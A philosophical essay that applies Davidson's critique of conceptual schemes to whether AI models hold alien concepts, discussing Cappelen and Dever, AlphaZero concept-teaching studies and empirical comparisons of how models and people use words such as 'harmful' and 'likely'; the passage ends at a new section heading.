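To organise a closet is to arrange the shoes and shirts inside it. If someone told you to organise the closet but not the shoes and shirts, you wouldn't know what to do. Davidson thinks the idea of a language organising the world is just as puzzling unless the world already contains separate things to arrange. If another language sorts the same things into different groups, we can explain the difference by pointing to those things. The same is true if a language organises experiences, such as stubbing a toe or hearing an oboe.

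Davidson says that we would have to tell experiences apart by familiar principles, but he gives little argument that every speaker would have to use them. This leaves room for a language that picks out different things altogether. A creature that sensed only magnetic fields, for example, might not single out toes or oboes.

The idea of fitting concerns whole sentences. A theory can fit the evidence collected so far and still be false, but the relativist means all possible evidence, past, present and future. Davidson argues that a theory that fits all of this is simply true, so talk of fitting adds nothing to the idea of truth. A foreign scheme would then be a set of largely true sentences that we can't translate.

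Davidson rejects this description by appealing to Tarski. Tarski required a theory of truth for German, if stated in English, to give the truth condition of each German sentence by translating it into English. Davidson takes this to be our best account of how the concept of truth works, and it relies on translation.

This is probably the weakest step. Tarski's requirement applies to theories of truth that we state in our own language. If a language can't be translated into English, nobody can state such a theory for it in English, but it doesn't follow that the language contains no truths. Davidson himself says only that there isn't much hope for a test of schemes that depends on separating truth from translation.

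Davidson also imagines that we can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian. Plutonian would then seem to be a language beyond our reach. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating, and says that if they told us so, we should wonder whether we had understood them. But if our translation of Saturnian had worked for years on every other subject, it would be odd to doubt it only here, since we accept what people tell us about many things we can't check.

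### When only part of a language resists

Partial failures of translation are much more common. Suppose you and a friend watch a ketch sail past, and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Both boats have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller mast stands. Your friend may have misjudged the mast's position. But if they have good eyesight and a clear view, they more likely use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. You apply the principle of charity when you interpret them this way.

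Davidson thinks larger differences are like the case of the person who calls emeralds "blue". He holds that if foreign speakers reject a sentence that we translate as something obviously true, no general principle or evidence can settle whether they disagree with us or have a different concept. So a partial failure of translation can't show that two speakers have different schemes, any more than a total failure can.

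Davidson also denies that everyone shares a single scheme. If we can't make sense of saying that schemes are different, he writes, "neither can we intelligibly say that they are one." He rejects the idea of a scheme itself, so his argument counts as much against the claim that models and people see the world in the same way as it does against the claim that models live in a world of their own.

Davidson's treatment of partial failure is open to question. Even if there is no sharp line between differing in belief and differing in concepts, there may be clear cases on each side, just as some men are clearly bald although no exact number of hairs makes a man bald. You could ask your friend where the smaller mast on a yawl goes, and the answer would usually show whether you differ in belief or in concepts. Davidson accepts many modest differences of this sort. He says one language may have simple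 words that nothing in another matches, and that we can be clear about such gaps because we can translate most of what surrounds them.

### People who never grow past nine

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel accused Davidson of idealism, meaning that Davidson made what exists depend on what minds like ours could think of. *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* gives a simple version of the thesis Nagel was attacking: necessarily, if something exists, then there could be someone who counts as one of us and conceives that it exists. To count as one of us is to have mental abilities neither much greater nor much smaller than Nagel's.

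Nagel asks us to imagine people whose mental age stays at nine all their lives. They would never understand general relativity, but it would still be true. If one of them argued that nothing could exist beyond what people like them could conceive, they would be wrong. Other beings might understand things we can't, just as we understand things these people can't, so we would be making the same mistake if we argued this way.

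Davidson's paper contains part of a reply. At the end, he insists that he has kept objective truth and that familiar objects make our sentences true or false. His argument is about what we could recognise as a language, so someone can accept it and still believe that there are facts nobody will ever think of.

But Nagel's example is also a problem for what Davidson says about languages. Suppose the nine-year-olds live among physicists. They can translate what the physicists say about lunch and the weather, so they have good reason to regard the physicists as speakers. They could then reasonably conclude that the physicists also mean something when they discuss the curvature of spacetime, although none of the nine-year-olds will ever be able to translate it. It would be strange to call this a difference of opinion, because the nine-year-olds have no opinions about spacetime. Similarly, if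 nearly everything a model wrote made sense, we could have some reason to think that an obscure remark it made meant something too.

### Recognising and learning foreign concepts

In his blog post *On the Concept of a Conceptual Scheme*, McGinn reaches a conclusion close to Davidson's without relying on translation. He argues that to think about your concept of red, I must be able to think about red, so I must have the concept too. If I can think about all your concepts, none of them is foreign to me. If I can't, I can point at you and say "that person's scheme", but I have no idea what I am talking about. McGinn accepts that wholly foreign schemes might exist, and denies only that we can form any conception of one. Schemes that overlap with ours cause no such difficulty.

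The choice McGinn offers leaves out the possibility of knowing a good deal about a concept without having it. Someone blind from birth can know that sighted people sort ripe tomatoes from unripe ones by colour, and can predict what they will do as a result. This knowledge is more than blind pointing, even if it is less than having a sighted person's concept of red.

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, make a related objection to Davidson. We might recognise that a creature's beliefs and desires guided how it sorted things into categories, yet find that none of our categories matched. For example, we might watch it consistently sort stones into two piles without being able to say what the stones in a pile had in common. Our failure to translate would not prove that the creature lacked concepts. Davidson could answer that we recognised the sorting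 only because we picked out the same stones it did. That is a fair reply to the claim that the creature's whole scheme is foreign, but there would still be one category we couldn't translate.

We could try to learn the category instead. Children learn their first language without translating it into anything, and an adult might live among the creatures until the two piles made sense. Kuhn gave his critics a similar answer in the 1980s, saying that a historian can learn to use the vocabulary of an old science without being able to translate it into modern terms. A defender of Davidson can reply that someone who has learned a foreign word can add it to English, as English speakers have added many others, and that the language is then translatable.

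This reply saves the claim that we can translate every language we understand, but it makes the claim much weaker. If a translation into English can use any number of borrowed words, two languages could start out with very little in common and still count as expressing the same scheme. Davidson could then rule out only languages that nobody could ever learn.

### A world inside the model

The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi suggested in 2024 that a language model has something like a scheme of its own. Denson (2025), in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, quotes Fazi's argument at length and answers it with Davidson's. Fazi starts from Immanuel Kant's idea that the mind combines many separate impressions into a unified view, and argues that models do something comparable when they combine vast numbers of relations between words. Fazi considers the language they produce genuine,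 but thinks it doesn't refer to anything outside. A model can connect the English "sea" with the Italian "mare", but not with memories of summers by the Mediterranean. It builds "not the *world* as such but *a* world".

Denson agrees that models produce real language but denies that their words are about an enclosed world of their own. When a chatbot invents a book that nobody wrote, we notice the mistake only because we take most of its words to be about the same books, authors and dates as ours. If its words were about a separate world, we would have no grounds for calling its claim wrong. Davidson likewise says that people's particular failures show up against a background of success.

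One might object that the model's real language is the numbers inside it, which nobody can translate into English. Denson replies that turning words into vectors isn't translation, so our inability to translate the numbers is no evidence of a rival conceptual scheme. We don't expect the electrical activity in a friend's brain to be a language either. This is a good answer to anyone who infers an alien worldview just because models compute with numbers, but it would not answer someone who had found, by studying the numbers, that a model grouped things in ways that people do not.

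Denson also replies to the point about the sea and the memories. A model trained on enough writing by people who grew up on the coast might associate "mare" with childhood summers at least as well as most speakers who grew up inland. On Denson's view, people in effect serve as the model's senses, because they saw the sea and wrote about it.

Denson admits, however, that when we talk to a chatbot, we usually don't suppose that it believes anything or holds anything true, yet we still interpret what it writes. Davidson's argument that we must find a speaker mostly right depends on the speaker holding some sentences true, so it doesn't apply when we make no such assumption.

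Denson tries to fill the gap with the beliefs of the people who wrote the training text. Training breaks the link between particular beliefs and particular outputs, but Denson thinks the writers' beliefs still shape the outputs as a whole and so connect them to our world. This is plausible, and close to the view that models inherit reference from human speakers. But it is a claim about where the words came from, so it needs a theory of how words keep their reference when a model recombines them, and Davidson's argument about schemes doesn't provide one.

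If the model has no beliefs, the point about errors is also weaker than it looks. We can spot a misprint in a railway timetable only because we take the rest of it to be about real trains, yet the timetable has no concepts. Denson has good reason to say that chatbots' sentences are, for us, about the ordinary world, but that leaves open whether the model's own states divide up that world as we do.

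### Alien contents

Cappelen and Dever use the absence of belief to argue in the opposite direction. Radical interpretation requires a speaker with beliefs and desires, or at least rational action or knowledge. If AI systems have nothing of the kind, Davidson's method doesn't apply to them, and so it can't show that their contents must be translatable into ours. Some of those contents might be alien, in that people don't have them.

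In one of their examples, people in some community are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches hospital records, weather reports, traffic data and much else, and finds a factor that seems responsible. It is present in some of the patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be a known parasite, or it might cut across all our categories, so that we would hardly know what to look for. Even then, we would know that the system was classifying things, and we might learn the category from examples.

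Cappelen and Dever's more extreme case is a system that draws maps and keeps redesigning its own methods. It adopts unfamiliar geometries, mixes distance with time and politics, and uses symbols that each depend on all the others for their meaning. Eventually, people might not recognise the results as maps. Davidson would ask what reason we then had to think they represented anything. Cappelen and Dever could reply that we had watched the maps develop from ones we could read, but this reason would become weaker as the system moved further from those.

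A model's words can also have familiar content that is fixed in an alien way. Metasemantics is the study of what makes words mean what they do, such as a speaker's intentions or a chain of earlier uses. Cappelen and Dever think these factors may differ between people and machines, so a model could mean harm by "harm" for quite different reasons than we do. They suggest, for example, that what GPT-3 means by "snow is white" might depend on how Common Crawl, an archive of web pages used in its training, extracts and stores text.

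They see that such proposals need limits. If someone says that a pet rock is announcing snow because it has quartz crystals in its upper left corner, we should ask why crystals would give a rock anything to announce. The same question applies to their suggestion about Common Crawl. Training on an archive affects what a model writes, but they don't explain why the details of the archive's storage would determine when a sentence is true. They describe much of the paper as exploratory, and it argues more convincingly that alien contents are possible than that any current model has them.

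Cappelen and Dever propose two ways of communicating with a system whose contents we can't translate. One is bridging, in which we find a content of our own that corresponds well enough to the system's. "I am in pain" doesn't mean the same as "ouch", because one reports a pain and the other expresses it, but someone who treated them as equivalent could still communicate. A description of a painting likewise captures part of what the painting shows.

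The other is integration, in which we acquire the content ourselves. We could easily define "gloobish" as "having whatever feature makes the system's red light flash", but that gives us only a label. To use "gloobish" as the system uses its own category, we would have to stand in the right relation to the system, perhaps by working with it for long enough. Cappelen and Dever warn that the usual relation, deferring to an expert, may not be available if the system doesn't know anything in the sense that experts do.

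### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Researchers have tried something like integration in chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts could nevertheless be predicted accurately from the activity of its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. The study tests whether people can learn a machine's way of grouping situations, but it can't show whether people and machines mean the same things by their words, because AlphaZero doesn't use language.

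Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a unit of knowledge that a vector can represent. From any position, AlphaZero examines many possible sequences of moves and prefers one. Let z⁺ₜ be the activity in the network at step t of the preferred sequence, and z⁻ₜ the activity at the same step of a worse one. The researchers searched for a vector v, with as few active entries as possible, such that

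v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Roughly, v stands for something that the preferred sequence has more of. For plans that avoid something, the inequality reverses. Other positions that satisfy the same inequalities serve as examples of the concept.

The researchers kept a candidate concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from the concept's examples to choose the final version's moves in new positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not account for those concepts' vectors consistently better than human games did. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates remained.

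The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them names or descriptions of the concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
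|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Of the 13 concepts, the grandmasters did better on eight after studying the solutions, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because thirteen whole-number changes with this average and breakdown can't have a standard error below about 0.32. The gain is therefore at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is reasonable evidence of improvement from a very small study. But the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated positions, and the players may simply have learned to look for surprising moves, as the researchers acknowledge.

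In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the position of Black's king. Several moves later, White could therefore give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still be better off, whereas the sacrifice would have lost without the pawn's advance.

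Davidson would say that we can describe this difference only because the grandmaster and AlphaZero share so much. They play on the same board, under the same rules, and both try to win. It is less clear whether they differ in belief or in concepts. The grandmasters' higher scores suggest that they learned something more general than the best move in one position, since correcting a belief about one position wouldn't help with new ones. They may have acquired a new concept, or they may have learned that familiar ideas, such as provoking a weakness, work more often than they had thought. Schut and colleagues say that players already knew elements of the strategy individually and that the combination was new. They also admit that it isn't obvious exactly what the two example positions have in common.

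The study supports the view that people can learn a foreign category from examples before anyone can translate it. The researchers could also identify a concept by its vector and predict which moves it favoured without being able to say fully what it was. This counts against McGinn's claim that we must either have a concept or point at it blindly. But the study provides little evidence about whether AlphaZero has concepts that people could never learn, because the researchers chose concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could pick up. The candidates they discarded may have been noise, peculiarities of a single position, or something harder to teach.

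Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found signs of partial difference within a single network. They studied a chess system with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. In its early layers, they could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65%. They take this to mean that the later layers represent chess in an increasingly alien way. A more ordinary explanation is that the later layers have to select a move and no longer need all the information that led to it. Failing to detect human concepts in those layers does not show that they contain alien ones.

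### Local differences over harm

If Davidson's argument works, it rules out a model that speaks a language we can recognise as a language but can't translate to any significant extent. Current chatbots aren't like that, since people understand most of what they write. Anyone who suspects that a model has unfamiliar concepts therefore has to say where its use of words, or its way of grouping cases, differs from ours. Davidson's argument doesn't rule out such differences, since he allowed for similar gaps between human languages.

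Cappelen and Dever apply the problem to a rule adapted from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, that no AI system may injure a human being or, by inaction, allow one to come to harm. If a system has no concept of harm, nobody can give it this rule as we understand it. They suggest looking for a related concept in the system, for example by checking whether facts about human flourishing determine that concept's content.

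Suppose a medical system had a concept that covered everything that shortens a person's life. The concept would be related to harm in the right way, and a rule that used it would forbid poisoning but permit the system to humiliate patients or publish their records. We can state the difference between this concept and our concept of harm in plain English, and the system could still agree with us about nearly everything else.

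## Comparing how models and people use words

Comparing how a model and people apply the word "harm" could reveal whether the model's concept differs from ours only in places. Because people also differ from each other, the model's agreement with people should be judged against their agreement with each other. If a model matches a person on 70% of cases, that is low if people match each other on 95%, but high if they match each other on 60%.

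### How far people differ

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) measured how much people's concepts differ for common nouns and the names of politicians. They asked 1,799 people in the United States questions like "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Each participant answered 36 such questions about a single animal or politician, then answered them all again. Participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each answer.

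People repeated their own answers 88% of the time, so they were not just guessing. Marti and colleagues put agreement between different people at 50% on average, and at 33% for some words. These agreement figures can't be plain percentages of matching answers, because when a question has two possible answers, pairs of people in a large group must match about half the time or more.

Their other measure is easier to interpret. They sorted people into groups with similar answers, using a statistical method that adds a group only if the better fit to the answers justifies the added complexity. With about 100 people per word, they found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The chance that two random people were in the same group ranged from 14% to 70% across the animals and from 13% to 33% across the politicians.

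People didn't notice these differences. On most questions they expected about two-thirds of others to agree with them, whatever the true figure was. Even people whose answer almost nobody shared usually thought most others agreed with them.

In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether a finch is smart. The number of groups was similar to that in the first experiment. Most people agreed that seals are slippery but were split over whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that some of these people may have disagreed about what "graceful" means rather than what "seal" means.

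These differences are in conceptual role, not in reference, since people who compare penguins to whales and people who compare them to chickens are both talking about penguins. So a difference of this kind and size between a model and a person is no reason to say that they mean different things, unless we also say that most pairs of people do.

### What "possible" means

Probability words are useful for comparing models with people because both can be asked to express them as numbers. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, how probable an event is, from 0 to 100, when described by each of 11 expressions ranging from "impossible" to "certain". They asked each model ten times about each expression and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people.

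The models put the expressions in the same order as people and gave similar numbers, though usually somewhat higher. People's numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, while the models' add up to about 96. The biggest difference was over "possible", which the models put at about 51 on average and people at about 37. People tend to put "possible" either near 0 or near 50, so hardly anyone means 37 by it, and the models' average is close to one of the two common human answers.

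People also differ in what they mean by other words. According to *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022), the median person puts "likely" at 70%, with a spread of about 11 points either way, and "unlikely" at 20%, with a spread of 15. A model that put "unlikely" at 30% would be above the median but well within the human range.

Testing words in context can show differences between models and people that testing them in a list does not. According to Petridis and colleagues, Belem and colleagues found that models give the same expression a higher number when it is attached to a statement they treat as true. People do this too, but much less. If someone calls an event unlikely and the model treats it as likely, the model may therefore misreport how confident the speaker was.

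Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, examined how models use expressions of confidence such as "very likely" in their own answers. They collected human confidence values for 115 expressions, had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 answer test questions using them, and checked whether the expressions that people consider more confident went with correct answers. These expressions did so more often than chance would predict in seven of eight combinations of model and test, but less often than chance for GPT-4o on a set of maths problems.

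Duan and colleagues conclude that models attach different levels of confidence to words such as "very likely" than people do. But their conclusion faces Davidson's problem of separating belief from meaning. If a model says "very likely" and is right only half the time, it may mean roughly "even odds", or it may mean what we mean and be overconfident. When Petridis and colleagues asked models, including GPT-4o, what numbers they attach to such words, the answers were mostly close to people's, which is some reason to suspect overconfidence. Either would mislead someone deciding whether to have an operation, but the remedies differ. A reader could correct for a different meaning with a glossary, whereas overconfidence is a fault in the model's judgement.

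### Smells, feelings and movements

A more general comparison uses ratings that psychologists have collected for thousands of words. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four models rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales. Seven scales covered qualities such as pleasantness, excitement and size. Six measured how much people experience something through a particular sense, and five covered movements of particular parts of the body. The researchers compared each model's ratings with those of individual people, and judged the match against how closely one person's ratings agree with another's.

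The table gives the number of scales on which there was no evidence that a model matched people less well than people matched each other.

| Model | Pleasantness, size and similar (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text. Each model's advantage over the text-only model from the same company was generally greater on scales more closely related to sight. This fits the idea that training on images helps, but the newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways.

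On pleasantness, all four models agreed with individual people more closely than people agreed with each other. This may be because a model that has learned from many people's writing gives something like their average opinion, which is usually closer to any one person's opinion than another person's is. The instructions also asked, for example, how exciting "human beings" think each word is, which a model can answer from what it has read about people.

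These models are now old. In May 2026, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (*The Grounding Gap*, 2026) ran a similar test on 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across 751 nouns and 14 scales, the best model's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.89 between two groups of people. Larger models did better, but even the newer ones were still weakest on the senses.

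The researchers found a much larger difference when models answered freely. They asked for four things that come to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, and sorted the answers into sensations and movements, feelings and other internal states, social matters, and associations with other words. The best model's pattern across these categories correlated with people's at only 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. In a second experiment with 236 abstract words, the corresponding correlations were 0.33 and 0.91. The models named fewer feelings and more verbal associations than people did, and resembled each other more than they resembled people. Larger models were not reliably closer to people.

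The figures of 0.97 and 0.91 make this gap look larger than the gap between a model and one person. They compare the average of one group of people with the average of another, and averaging removes most individual differences. Running a model ten times is more like asking one person ten times than asking ten people. But averaging can't explain why so many models lean the same way.

First associations with a word are also a loose guide to its meaning. One person may think of a courtroom when they hear "justice" and another of a childhood quarrel, and they may still agree about which verdicts are unjust. But first associations could affect what a model does without specific prompting. If a manager asks for a list of the harms of publishing staff salaries, a model might leave out humiliation even though it would rate humiliation as painful when asked.

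### Robins and penguins

Most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more than 40 open models, with up to 72 billion parameters, make such fine distinctions within categories. The test used 1,049 items in 34 categories from 1970s psychology experiments.

The researchers used an algorithm to group the items by their vectors, without asking the models any questions. They then compared the groups with people's categories on a scale where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means identical groups. The models scored about 0.55, so they captured much of the difference between, say, birds and furniture. The researchers also measured how close each item's vector was to its category's vector, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared the results with people's ratings of how typical the item was of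 the category. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models, though it reached about 0.4 for some older and much smaller ones.

Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress categories and lose nuance that people keep. In support, they show that the models' groups score higher than people's categories on a measure that rewards few, tight clusters. The models' groups score higher partly because the algorithm that made them searches for tight clusters. The low correlations are better evidence, but a network might store typicality other than as the distance between two vectors. Asking a model directly about robins and penguins would test how it uses the word "bird", which these measurements do not test.

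### Defining a word and misapplying it

In one exchange, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then failed to follow the scheme in its own writing, although it could apparently recognise that its words didn't rhyme. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, say that no person would give this combination of answers. They call it potemkin understanding, after the fake villages said to be all façade. A model has potemkin understanding of a concept if it passes a test that would show understanding in a person, but doesn't understand the concept.

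The argument begins with why short exams work for people. People misunderstand haikus, for example, in only a few ways, and each produces a regular pattern of mistakes. A student who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables will get the definition wrong and make the same mistake in every haiku. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out every mistake a student is likely to make, even though nobody can check every poem the student might call a haiku.

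Mancoridis and colleagues state this formally. Let f be a way of understanding a concept, which sorts every relevant example or definition into correct and incorrect, and let f* be the right way. Let F_h be the set of ways in which people understand the concept, rightly or wrongly. A set of questions S is a good test for people if

for every f in F_h, if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*.

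The guarantee covers only members of F_h. If a model can misunderstand a concept in a way that no person would, it can answer every question in S correctly and still misapply the concept elsewhere. So an exam that shows that a person understands medical consent might not show that a model does.

To see how often this happens, the researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time at producing an example that met given conditions, and 40% of the time at editing an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. They misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples, which is reported as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing.

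The researchers also asked models to judge examples that the same models had just produced. After the same correction for guessing, GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, did so less than 2% of the time. A model that contradicts itself lacks a consistent concept that we could learn as we would a foreign one, so it is harder for an interpreter to say what the model means by the word.

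The main weakness of the study is that no people took the same tests. Some of the examples came from a web forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts decided which of them showed a given psychological bias. Plenty of students can define the sunk cost fallacy and would still disagree with the experts about some of these posts. The researchers give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but these don't show how often people make other mistakes. *Avoiding Conflict* also cites evidence that, in people, some brain disorders damage one kind of competence with words and spare another.

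The models are also out of date, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The argument about exams doesn't depend on the rates. Anyone who infers from a model's exam results that it understands a concept is assuming that its possible misunderstandings are like people's, and this assumption needs separate evidence.

### Easy questions, asked more than once

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) provides newer evidence on how evenly models apply what they know. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, so the test can show whether a model that answers one version correctly also answers the others correctly.

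The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when the researchers counted a family of question variants only if the model was consistently right across all the variants and repeated tries. Yet each of these models could answer correctly at least some of the time for every family. Mistakes about what was in a picture made up 73% of wrong answers.

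Many of these errors look like slips rather than misunderstandings. A model with a 97% chance of answering each question correctly has only about an 89% chance of getting four in a row right, even if its mistakes are random. A model that miscounts the steaming mugs has probably misjudged the picture, like the friend who calls a ketch a yawl after misjudging where the mast stands. It would be odd to conclude that the model means something unusual by "steam". The researchers also chose questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once, so models presumably do better on easy questions in general.

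If a model calls something harmful once and harmless the next time, a single answer doesn't show how it uses the word. Researchers have to repeat their questions and vary the wording before they can treat a disagreement between the model and people as a difference in concepts.

### Coining words

When no existing word fits a model's concept, people could invent one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines have different concepts. They suggest that new words could be used to teach machines precise human concepts and to name mach concepts so that people could learn them. A good new word, they say, should be general enough to reuse in many contexts but specific enough to convey precise information.

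Researchers coined one word that controls the length of a model's answers and another that makes its answers more varied. Both words express ideas people already have, so they show that a coined word can direct a model, but not that it can teach people a concept they lack. The chess grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves are better evidence that people can learn such concepts from a model, although they learned without any words.

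People can also control a model with a word without knowing what the word means. Suppose a coined word reliably made a model's answers shorter, so people glossed it as "brief". If the word also made the model leave out warnings, the gloss would be incomplete, and people would learn this only by looking at many answers. Ordinary words could have unexpected effects too. The model might define "brief" as a dictionary does and still leave out warnings whenever a user asked it to be brief. Testing whether a model shares our meaning for a word therefore has to cover both how the model uses the word and how it responds when people use it.

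### Concepts before values

Rane and colleagues argue that people and AI systems must share concepts before they can share values. They propose that systems that infer what people want from their behavior should infer a person's concepts and values together, instead of assuming that the person understands the situation the way the system represents it.

An invented example shows why. A woman clicks "accept" on a website's notice about sharing her data. The system estimates whether she minds the sharing, starting from a 50% probability that she does. Suppose she is also equally likely to see the notice as a request for permission or only as something that covers the page she wants to read. If she minds and sees it as a request, she has a 10% chance of clicking "accept". Otherwise the chance is 90%.

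A system that takes for granted that she sees a request calculates the probability that she minds as

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 10%.

A system that allows for both ways of seeing the notice calculates it as

0.5 × (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) / [0.5 × (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) + 0.5 × 0.9] = 36%.

The difference gets worse with more evidence. If she accepts ten such notices in a row, the system that ignores concepts puts the probability that she minds at almost zero. The other system still puts it at one in three, because someone who sees the notices as obstacles would also keep clicking through them.

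This supports the claim that one can't reliably learn what people value while ignoring how they see things. It doesn't show that a system must learn people's concepts before their values, since the better system learns about both at once. Shared concepts wouldn't be enough either, because a swindler may understand consent perfectly well and use that understanding to fake it.

### A hundred borderline cases

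Suppose researchers want to test whether a model means what people mean by "harmful". They write 100 borderline cases, such as a doctor delaying bad news until after a wedding, and ask a large group of people and several models whether each is harmful. Suppose that in every case 70% of people choose one answer and 30% the other. Two people then agree on a case with probability

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

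If a model sides with the majority in a proportion m of the cases, it agrees with a randomly chosen person at a rate of

0.7m + 0.3(1 − m) = 0.3 + 0.4m.

| Who answers | Cases in which they side with the majority | Average agreement with a person |
|---|---|---|
| A typical person | 70 | 58% |
| Model A | 100 | 70% |
| Model B | 55 | 52% |

Model A agrees with people more than they agree with each other, but this may only be because it has learned to predict the most common answer, which training on human text would encourage. The higher agreement therefore doesn't show that the model understands harm better than people do.

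Chance is a poor explanation for Model B's score, even though the gap of six points looks small. If people's answers to different cases were independent, only about one person in a thousand would side with the majority in 55 cases or fewer.

People's answers probably aren't independent, though. Suppose instead that 30% of people have a stricter concept of harm and disagree with the other 70% in every case. Two people still agree 58% of the time on average, but the strict people agree with a randomly chosen person only 30% of the time. Someone who knew only the averages would think Model B was further from the norm than nearly anyone, when it would be closer to the norm than 30% of people. Researchers should therefore compare a model with the full range of individual people, and check whether its pattern of answers resembles that of any group.

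Even a gap that survives this check has several possible explanations. The model may disagree with people about the facts, such as whether the patient would have wanted to know. It may have misread the cases, or its training may have made it reluctant to call anything harmless. Asking each question twice would help identify slips. If people repeat their answers 88% of the time, as they did in a study by Marti and colleagues, even two people with the same concept would agree only about 88% of the time. Changing one fact in a case and asking again would help distinguish different beliefs from different concepts. If the model changes its verdict when told that the patient had asked for the delay, it treats the patient's wishes as relevant to harm.

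The researchers would also need to include clear cases, on which nearly everyone agrees. A model that did well on the borderline cases but called a stabbing harmless would be more worrying than Model B, yet that error would barely lower its average score.

### Plus and quus

No such test can cover every case. In 1982 Kripke, developing an idea of Ludwig Wittgenstein's, imagined someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, they answer 125. A sceptic says that, by their past use of "plus", they should have answered 5. Perhaps they always meant quus, where

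x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Kripke's sceptic points out that every sum a person has done fits both plus and another function that gives different answers only for sums they have never done. The person might reply that they were following a rule, such as counting two heaps of marbles together. But the sceptic can give "count" a similarly odd interpretation that fits all their past counting. The sceptic concludes that no fact about the person makes it true that they meant plus.

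The sceptic's argument applies to people as much as to models, so it gives no special reason to doubt that models share our meanings. In practice, nobody worries that a child who has learned to add small numbers will answer 5 to larger sums, because children don't make that mistake. This assumption about human error, which Mancoridis and colleagues identified, is less safe for a model. The image classifier that detected snow instead of wolves had learned something a bit like quus, since it gave the right answers until it was shown a wolf on grass.

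Perfect agreement on 100 cases would likewise be consistent with many concepts. With only 20 further cases, each either harmful or not, over a million (2²⁰) ways of classifying them would fit the same 100 answers. Most would be bizarre, and it is reasonable to consider them unlikely. But finding a rare difference takes a much larger test. If a model departs from our use of "harmful" in one case in 1,000, a random sample of 100 cases has a 90% chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 cases, and even then the result applies only to cases like the ones sampled.

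## Comparing the structure inside models with human meaning

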